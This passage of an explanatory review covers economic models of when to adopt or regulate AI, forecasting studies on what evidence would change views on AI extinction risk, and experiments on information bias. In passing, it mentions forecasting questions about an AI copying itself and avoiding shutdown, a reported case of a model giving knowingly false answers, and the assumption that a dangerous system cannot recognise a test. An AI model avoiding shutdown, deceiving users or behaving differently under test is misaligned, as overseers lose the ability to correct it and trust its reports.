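Society learns about the risk only as time passes. In the example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so 20 years without a disaster lower μ to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. With η at 50% and damage of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement delays adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage if something goes wrong, and the damage keeps growing in sectors that are stuck with it.

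Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is no early benefit to weigh against the risk. By their formula, the first sector should adopt the slower-improving technology after about 18 years. If that technology were 20% better from the start, the first sector should adopt it after about three years, but full adoption would still take about 35 years.

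*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which harm can be discovered only when people use the AI. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it. Gans calls this "learning by doing", as opposed to the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

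The regulator's example shows how much the assumption matters. The table gives the best first-year choice, with its expected value in brackets.

| | News arrives with time | News comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| System can be withdrawn | Release to everyone (7.2) | Release to everyone (7.2) |
| System cannot be withdrawn | Release to nobody (6.0) | Release to 62.5% of users (3.1) |

A regulator that expects harm to outweigh benefit may also have a reason to release a system. At a 50% probability of harm, the expected first-year result is a loss of 1. If the regulator can withdraw the system, the loss is worth accepting for an even chance of gaining 10 in the second year. This stays true up to a probability of 62.5%. If the system can't be withdrawn, the case is very weak. Releasing it to 42% of users is worth just 0.04 at a 50% probability of harm, and at 52% the regulator should release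 it to nobody. (Some of the solutions printed in Gans's manuscript contain algebra errors, so these figures come from its payoff functions.)

Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay, and Gans often favours speed, mainly because they disagree about whether people can learn about a technology's harms without adopting it. Each view is probably right for some harms. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when a product behaves the same in the laboratory as in use, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the product. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how a whole population behaves.

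If news arrives with time and approval is permanent, the regulator in the example should wait at any probability of harm above 29%, so refining an estimate from 40% to 50% would not change its decision. Knowing how the news will arrive could. A regulator that thought the two ways equally likely should release the system to 25% of users, for an expected value of 3.75, and learning which was correct would be worth a further 0.79. Studying how much tests before release can reveal may therefore be more useful than commissioning another estimate of the risk.

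### Testing on a limited number of users

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm its product will do to other people. They derive a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is low, the regulator lets the developer release the product to everyone. Otherwise it requires a test on a limited number of users, then approves or withdraws the product depending on the result.

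The model also gives the size of the test. If κ is the number of testers needed for a certain result, a test on n people gives a result with probability (n/κ)^α. The best n is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where N is the population and Λ is the expected future gain per person from having a result, divided by the expected net harm per tester. Suppose N is 1 million, κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5. If Λ is 1%, the best test has 2,500 people and a 50% chance of giving a result. If Λ is 2% or more, the regulator should test all 10,000. Even a small gain per person can justify the test because so many people share it, as with the health agency's trials.

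A limit on the number of users works better than a tax because it works whatever the developer believes. A developer that has to pay for any damage will still release too early if it doesn't expect to cause any. A regulator could correct for this optimism with a tax on expected damage, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

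Financial regulators use a similar approach. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, where firms test products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". Their rule allows a product to ship only after a test, unless the expected harm is low. It also assumes that the regulator can reverse a release, so it suits a chatbot that gives bad financial advice much better than a model whose weights anyone can download.

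### Growth against the risk of extinction

When the possible harm is extinction, a society cannot adopt the technology, observe the harm and then withdraw. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of this risk faster economic growth could justify. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a fixed risk of extinction. Society should stop when

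value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

In the United States the left side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough for the left side to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, so society should never start. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10% / 6, or about 1.7%.

How long society should keep using the AI depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion that changed Growiec and Prettner's threshold. With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and a γ of 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

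Jones's other model has a single, immediate risk. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth. Halving the death rate matters far more, because the lives it saves can be weighed directly against the lives lost to extinction. A planner with γ at 2 who put the risk of extinction at 10% would reject an AI that only made people rich but accept one that also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Research on what AI could do for medicine could therefore change this planner's decision, while better forecasts of economic growth could not.

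Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The 91% figure is an extreme case, because Jones chose a rate at which the future with AI is almost undiscounted.

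Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's simpler model by allowing 2% growth when the AI is off. In one case this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Houlden then adds pauses that make AI safer. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% changes the value of the future by between about −0.4% and +3.3%. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger cut.

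Houlden also calculated the best length of pause if the risk falls by 10% or 20% a year. In the original results, it was best not to pause in most cases. In August 2025 Houlden announced that the code had found local optima instead of global ones, and that pausing is worthwhile in some further cases when the code is corrected. This kind of error can happen when a short pause does slightly more harm than good but a long one does much better, because the search ends after testing the short pause. The original table is still in the post, and it probably understates the case for pausing.

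### Choosing a launch date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. A successful launch would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and a failed launch would kill everyone. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives a longer life expectancy at any risk of failure below 97%.

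Waiting allows time for safety work, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let r be the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The starting risk doesn't appear in this expression. It affects how long the wait is, but not how safe the system should be at launch.

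| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety progress is slow but useful. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, too many people die during the wait for each small gain in safety. A planner who starts from a 50% risk and learns that safety work cuts it by 10% a year instead of 1% should wait 9.4 years instead of launching at once. Life expectancy then rises from 700 years to about 910.

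The best wait also depends heavily on the size of the medical benefit. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait roughly doubles, from 9.4 years to 19.5, if a successful launch adds only 20 years of life. A 3% discount rate lengthens the original 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and it would still be about 3.6 years even with an unlimited improvement in quality.

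Bostrom then lets the pace of safety progress change. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and progress is moderate because researchers can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 starts when they have the real system, and it has four parts:

- **2a:** very rapid progress for weeks or months.
- **2b:** fast progress for about a year.
- **2c:** progress at about the Phase 1 rate for several years.
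- **2d:** very slow progress from then on.

The best plan is often to pause for a few months or years at the start of Phase 2. In some cases it is also worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the rapid progress sooner. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress in 2a and 2b, which the model assumes. Researchers would plausibly learn a lot from the real system, but if they didn't, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. Hurrying could also eliminate the chance to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause would have the leading developer give up some of its lead, but he estimates current leads at only a few months, and a race could erase those.

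### When tests reveal the risk

Bostrom also considers a planner who, unlike the planner in the versions so far, doesn't know how dangerous the system is. At the start of Phase 2, this planner thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the true risk by another 20%, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and delay longer after failures.

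Leaving aside the safety progress between tests, passing the first test lowers the planner's average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and passing the second lowers it to 12%. Failing the first test raises it to about 80%. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so the results barely help distinguish the two. The tests are mainly useful for identifying very dangerous systems.

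Tests raise expected welfare in this model, but only by a small percentage. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that real tests could also guide safety work. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Many critics object to counting only people alive today. They point out that living people also care about their children's lives and whether humanity continues, and that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over decades or centuries. Bostrom defends the narrow focus as a way to work out one component of a more complex moral view, and argues that real policy puts much more weight on current citizens than on all possible future people. The paper also notes that concern for grandchildren favours waiting, while concern for elderly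 parents favours speed.

The restriction greatly affects the result. If humanity's survival has an extra value, beyond the lives of people now living, equal to 1,400 years of life for each of them, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 17. This assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that nothing else threatens humanity during the delay. If the extra value is ten times larger, the wait is about 39 years. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's estimates could therefore still favour a much longer delay because they place more value on humanity's survival, and no forecast would resolve that disagreement.

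Another criticism is that the model has only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long and healthy life. A launch could also leave a few people with complete power over everyone else, which some critics consider a likely result of AI that obeys whoever controls it. Including such outcomes would lower the value of a launch, and would generally favour a longer wait if waiting made them less likely.

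Critics also say the paper gives too little attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that medical progress would justify a longer wait, but thinks progress has been slow so far. In one version of the model, death rates fall to the post-launch level as soon as AGI is ready. This makes the best pause longer, but not dramatically longer with a 3% discount rate, because people still want the better life sooner.

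Bostrom's paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work could move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Critics reply that most of these are ways for a pause to fail, and don't show that going faster would be safer. That is a reasonable reply to some items on the list, but a pause that moved work to less careful developers could leave the world worse off than no pause. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

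### Keeping options open in regulation

The case for waiting to legislate is strongest when a law would be hard to repeal and good evidence is likely to arrive soon. Even the prospect of new rules can discourage innovation. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

But waiting keeps the government's options open only if it can act on the evidence when it comes. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the regulator approves the system now and has a probability w of being able to withdraw it if it proves harmful. Approval is then worth 2.4 + 4.8w and waiting is worth 6, so approving now is better if w is above 75%. Reliable legal powers to withdraw products could therefore justify an earlier release.

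Preparing to limit the damage can have the same effect. If better cybersecurity and other defences cut the damage from 22 to 15 a year, permanent approval is worth 8 and waiting is still worth 6, so the regulator should approve immediately. The news at the end of the year is then worth 2 instead of 4.8, because it prevents a smaller loss. Gans finds more generally that when people learn about harm through use, a government that invests in reducing harm has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn.

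Gans also discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to set required results, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Officials could then revise the goal without writing every technical rule themselves, though companies might gain too much influence over the regulators they pay. Another possibility is to fund several different AI designs, so that if the leading one turned out to be harmful, a regulator could steer developers towards a safer one.

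Measures like these cost money even if AI turns out to be safe, but a government can cancel most of them more easily than it can recall a widely copied model. A strict technical standard written into law is harder to change, so there is more reason to wait for evidence before adopting one. An expiry date would reduce the harm from adopting a standard too early, as long as legislators were willing to let the standard lapse.

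## Studies that ask forecasters what would change their minds

A regulator deciding whether to wait needs to know what news is likely to arrive and how much difference it would make. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to find this out in two studies. It asked people to name future events that would change their estimates of the risk from AI, then calculated how much each event could be expected to change those estimates. Both studies call the result "value of information", but it measures informativeness, because the calculation doesn't include any actions.

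### From interviews to questions

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. They usually named one event that could happen by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070. The resulting diagram is called a conditional tree, and each event in it raises or lowers the probability of what follows.

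The team turned the interviews into 75 questions with detailed rules for settling the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each one to help the team choose a shorter list. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 of these questions and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two forecasting platforms. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. Eleven experts answered smaller sets of questions.

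### How the score works

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. Some event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 5%. The risk if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers, because the two possible estimates must average out to today's:

(1% − 0.1 × 5%) / 0.9 = 0.56%.

The score uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a probability that moves from p to q, the divergence in bits is

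D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving from 1% to 5% gives 0.0596 bits, and moving from 1% to 0.56% gives 0.0017. The average, weighted by the chance of each move, is 0.1 × 0.0596 + 0.9 × 0.0017 = 0.0075 bits.

Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would give this forecaster 0.0808 bits, the most they could gain. The question therefore scores 0.0075 / 0.0808, or 9.3% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum makes scores comparable between people who start from very different estimates, because someone who is already nearly certain has few bits left to gain.

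### Which questions scored highest

The interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions with similar deadlines (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, the interview questions were on average eleven times as informative as the platform questions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The table gives average scores for some of the questions.

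| Event and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively (2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Specialists say extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
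| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (2027) | 0.28% | not asked |

The OpenAI question scored highest of the ten from the platforms. Questions about whether AI could make a good film or beat a top grandmaster at chess scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues say the overall result is unsurprising, since platform users pick questions that interest them rather than ones that would predict extinction.

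The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%. Both groups learned something from questions about concrete harm, but questions about alignment mattered much more to the experts. One reason may be that the superforecasters read some questions differently. On average, they thought extinction less likely if no aligned general AI existed by 2070, perhaps because they took this to mean that no general AI existed at all.

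The experts also expected to learn much more from the questions with late deadlines (5.9% on average) than from those resolving by 2030 (0.63%). This matters to anyone who wants to delay a decision until the risk is clearer, because the experts expected to learn little this decade from any single question on the list.

Several answers together could change a forecast more than one alone. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four high-scoring events. Their average estimate at the time was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

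### How reliable the scores are

One superforecaster's answer accounts for most of the 3.55% score. This person gave AI only a 0.5% chance of shutting large numbers of people out of public life by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That answer scores 25% of the maximum, while the other seven answers average about 0.5%. Without it, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which is still more than six times the platform average, so the main comparison still holds.

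The ranking within the list is much less secure. No difference between any two interview questions was statistically significant. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute scores and their 20-minute scores two months later was 0.03. The superforecasters had all initially given a score of zero to the question of whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years, which came second in the main survey. The later questions gave much more stable results, although a single person was responsible for the top score there too.

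Many respondents struggled with conditional forecasts. Some first answers implied that extinction and the event together were more likely than extinction with or without the event, which is impossible, and the researchers had those respondents try again. McCaslin and colleagues add that nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over decades. All the experts were worried about AI and none of the superforecasters were, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of worry. The authors warn readers not to put much weight on individual scores.

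### A high score can be worth nothing

In the worked example, the answer moves the forecaster's estimate of the risk from 1% to either 5% or 0.56%. Whether that is useful depends on the decision threshold, which is the level of risk above which a policy is worth adopting. The table covers policies with their own thresholds, each of which would prevent extinction if it were coming. The last column gives the answer's value as a share of the oracle's value for the same decision.

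| Threshold for the policy | Best choice now | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | 0 |
| 0.8% | Adopt | Adopt | Don't adopt | 28% |
| 2% | Don't adopt | Adopt | Don't adopt | 31% |
| 10% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | 0 |

The informativeness score is 9.3% in every row. For a policy justified at any risk above 0.1%, the answer changes the forecaster's belief but has no value for the decision.

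The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose a second question is about an event that has a 10% chance of happening and would lower the risk from 1% to 0.2%. Its score is 0.9%, a tenth of the first question's. But for a policy with a threshold of 0.4%, answering the second question is worth 5% of perfect information, while answering the first is worth nothing. The question with the lower score is therefore the better one to research for that policy.

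The score can still help rule out questions, because an answer that wouldn't move the probability of extinction at all can't change any choice that depends only on that probability. It also equals the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score, a common way of grading probability forecasts.

A question that scores zero can still be useful, because many choices depend on things other than the forecast it was scored against. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant with the alias Eve, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but would stay at 3% if it happened. The question therefore scores zero for Eve's view of catastrophe, but it could still be very valuable to an official setting a hospital's security budget.

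### Looking for the source of a disagreement

The institute's second study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

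The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning events that would greatly change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of the four that the researchers developed furthest.

To find out which events would bring the two sides together, the researchers used a measure called value of discrimination. It is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect once the answer is known. The institute measures disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, but percentage points show the idea well enough. Take a worried person at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, who are 24 points apart:

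| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap between them | | 24.5 points | 19.5 points |

These two also disagree about how likely the event is, so the measure uses the geometric mean of their odds. Their odds are 1 and 1/9, which gives combined odds of 1/3, or a probability of 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 19.5 = 20.75 points, so the answer should narrow the 24-point gap by 3.25 points.

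All of this convergence occurs because they disagree about how likely the event is. If the sceptic also thought it 50% likely, and would move to 1.5% or 0.5%, the expected gap would be 24 points, the same as now. In general, when two people with consistent beliefs agree on how likely an event is, its value of discrimination can't be positive. Their current forecasts already take the possible answers into account, so neither can expect the news to favour their side. A good crux therefore has to be an event to which the two sides assign different probabilities.

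The best question the study found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive finding would persuade some sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. A negative finding would reassure the worried group, since AI would have progressed for several more years without the danger appearing. However, the question's wording could make the result hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that one criterion looked much harder to meet than the others for a large model that runs on specialised hardware.

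Over eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic's estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, not to anything a sceptic had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The same team later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

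The two sides were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

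Even a gap this large in the probability of catastrophe may not matter for a given policy. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the sceptics' median answer was 1% and the worried group's was 32%. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". For anyone who agrees, settling the dispute would not help them choose that policy. But in Growiec and Prettner's model, a moderately cautious planner would accept an extinction risk of at most about 0.28% in exchange for rapid growth. The sceptics' 0.12% is below that threshold and the worried group's 20% is above it, so whether this planner should build the AI would depend on which group is right.

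### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A forecast of how much a policy would reduce the risk comes closer to measuring decision value, because the decision-maker can choose the policy. McCaslin and colleagues describe such "risk mitigation forecasts" as a later stage of the process, in which forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

Suppose the risk is 1%, and a policy is worth adopting if it cuts that risk by at least 0.3 percentage points. The policy is equally likely to remove 10% or 90% of the risk, so its average cut is 0.5 points and an official should adopt it. Finding out how well the policy works would be worth 0.1 points of risk, because half the time the official would avoid adopting a policy that falls 0.2 points short of the threshold. Learning whether the event in the earlier example will happen, the question that scored 9.3%, would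 be worth only a fifth as much, or 0.02 points. If the event didn't happen, the policy's expected cut would be 0.28 points, just below the threshold.

Such forecasts are easy to misread as estimates of a policy's effect. One of the platform questions was whether the United States would limit computing power before 2050. A forecaster's estimate of extinction risk "if limits are in place" doesn't show how much the limits change that risk, because governments are more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, extinction is possible only if it is hard, and limits would halve the risk in that case from 4% to 2%. If governments adopt limits in 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones, the risk is 1.6% given limits and 0.8% without them. The conditional forecasts would make the limits appear to double the risk, although they actually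 halve it. The researchers could avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a government adopted the limits for an unrelated reason.

The same difficulty affects forecasts about "warning shots", accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. In the first study, the experts' estimates of extinction risk rose by an average factor of 1.9 if AI shut large numbers of people out of public life. A reader of the forum version, posted by Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024), objected that a shock like this might lead governments to act and reduce the risk. One of the authors replied that the worried group in the second study did expect lower risk after a series of accidents that killed many people or caused great damage. An official most needs to know how the risk would differ between a strong and a weak response, but a single forecast for the accident averages over both.

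### What has happened since

Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, but events have already answered some of them. One was whether a leading company's AI would behave deceptively, and on a literal reading of the rules, the answer is already yes. The question's short summary mentions a costly incident, but the full rules also count a public report by a top company that one of its most advanced models was deceptive. OpenAI published such a report in September 2024, a month after the study appeared, saying that its o1-preview model had occasionally given answers it had reason to know were false, such as invented references.

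The superforecasters had given this event a 32% chance and the experts 66%. If it happened, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction would rise by an average factor of 3.2, and the experts' by 1.1. McCaslin and colleagues proposed asking people again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as predicted, and they could already do so for this question. The superforecasters may well have pictured something more alarming than invented references. If so, the score applies to a more alarming event than the rules require.

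Progress has also changed the meaning of the experts' top question, which asks whether aligned general AI will exist by 2070. To count as general, a system must average 90% on a test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems. By the end of 2024, the best models averaged more than 90% on the first test. The answer now depends mainly on whether safety researchers trust such systems, so "no aligned general AI" can no longer reasonably be read as "no general AI". The superforecasters' low score for this question may depend on that reading.

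Both studies use each person's own probability for an event, so a poor forecast of AI progress also distorts the scores. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that later occurred. People this surprised by the events may also be poor judges of how much those events will change their minds.

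## Experiments on the demand for useless information

A question can score highly for informativeness without affecting a policy choice, but people may want the answer anyway. Psychologists call it information bias when people want information for a decision that no possible answer would change. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is then zero, so anyone who pays for the information loses money unless they benefit in some other way.

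Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave people problems about fictitious diseases. According to Changing Minds' *Information Bias*, many participants wanted more medical tests even when they already had enough information.

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of having disease A and a 10% chance each of having B or C, and each disease needs a different treatment. A test is always positive for B, always negative for C, and equally likely to be positive or negative for A. A positive result has a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and leaves the chance of A at 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. A negative result does the same. The doctor should therefore treat A whatever the result, even though the test seems useful because it rules out either B or C.

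### Paying to postpone a decision

In the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, 200 students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii (described in Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993, *Reason-based choice*). The offer would expire the next day, but they could pay a non-refundable $5 to keep it open for another day. One group imagined that they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that they would get the result just after the offer expired.

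| Exam result | Buy the holiday | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

In a separate group of 123 students who saw both the "passed" and "failed" versions, two thirds made the same choice in each. The result could therefore change the choice of only about a third of students, yet 61% would pay to wait for it. About 30% would pay to wait even when they already knew the result, perhaps to get another day to think, so not knowing the result explains only about half of the 61%.

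Shafir and colleagues think people want a definite reason for their choice. A student who passes can treat the holiday as a reward, and one who fails can treat it as a consolation, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

They found a similar pattern with a gamble that offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Of 98 students asked to imagine they had already played once, 69% would play again if they had won and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% if they didn't know the result.

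Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020) repeated both experiments with 890 people recruited online. The holiday result replicated. FORRT's replication record, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, lists its strength as 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 in the original. The gambling result did not replicate, so the evidence that people will pay for an answer they don't need is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why they do.

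### When waiting changes the choice

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found that people who wait for information may then give it too much weight. This could be a larger loss than paying $5 for a useless answer, which is a small one.

In one of their scenarios, students considered a course that they would have no other chance to take. Of 140 students who knew that a less popular professor would teach it, 82% would register. Another 149 students didn't know whether they would get that professor or an excellent one, and could wait a day to find out. More than half waited. When they learned that it would be the less popular professor, nearly half of them decided not to register.

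The table shows how often people said yes in six such choices. In each row, both groups ended up with the same information. The second group includes people who decided without waiting.

| Choice and news | Knew from the start | Could wait for the news |
|---|---|---|
| Take a course with the less popular professor | 82% | 71% |
| Admit a student with a B average, not an A | 57% | 46% |
| Approve a mortgage for someone with a $5,000 unpaid debt, not $25,000 | 29% | 56% |
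| Buy a CD player after a $90 repair bill, not a free repair | 91% | 55% |
| Enter a raffle where the winner pays $30, not $10 | 57% | 23% |
| Accept $2 of a $10 pot, not $5 | 80% | 65% |

The last two choices involved real money. The raffle is weak evidence because it had only 45 participants and more than half of the second group declined before hearing the price. The last choice, with 133 students, is more convincing. Students who rejected the $2 got nothing, and more of them rejected it after waiting, so the average payment fell from $1.60 to $1.30. Some students may have thought it worth $2 to punish an unfair offer, but the offer was the same whether or not they had waited.

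Bastardi and Shafir think people infer that the answer must matter because they waited for it, and then make whichever choice it seems to favour. Among participants who had waited and learned that the applicant owed $5,000, 72% approved the mortgage if the alternative was a $25,000 debt, but only 29% did so if the alternative was a $1,000 debt. When the scenario mentioned no alternative, waiting had no significant effect.

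A variation on the CD player problem supports this explanation. In this version, the option to wait included the fact that the shops were closed for the day anyway. About 70% of people still waited, but most of them then bought the player. The closed shops gave them another reason to wait, so they had less cause to conclude that the repair bill mattered.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Princeton University reports that Shafir asked dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Of those who first chose to be tested for compatibility, 65% were willing to donate, compared with 44% of those who knew from the start that they were suitable.

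The same mistake could make a free AI forecast harmful. For the funder who is 80% confident of short timelines, the 80%/30% forecaster's answer has an EVSI of zero because the fast programme is better either way. But if that funder has delayed a decision for the forecast and feels obliged to act on it, they will switch away from the fast programme when the answer is "long", which lowers the expected payoff from 7.2 to 5.3. The forecaster answers "long" 30% of the time, so the average loss is 0.58. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the funder makes the best choice after each answer.

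Waiting for information can also improve a decision. Bastardi and Shafir note that if people would normally give a fact too little weight, having to seek it out may correct the mistake. The funder who starts at 40% should switch after a "long" forecast, so if that funder usually ignores forecasts, waiting for one might help.

### Paying for confidence

People may also buy useless information because they want to feel sure of a choice. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, told students that a computer would put $20 in box A or box B. The computer would pick one of two urns at random, then choose the box by drawing a ball marked A or B from that urn. In one version, every ball in the first urn was marked A, and 60% of those in the second were. Box A was therefore the better choice with either urn, but students could pay to learn which urn the computer had picked.

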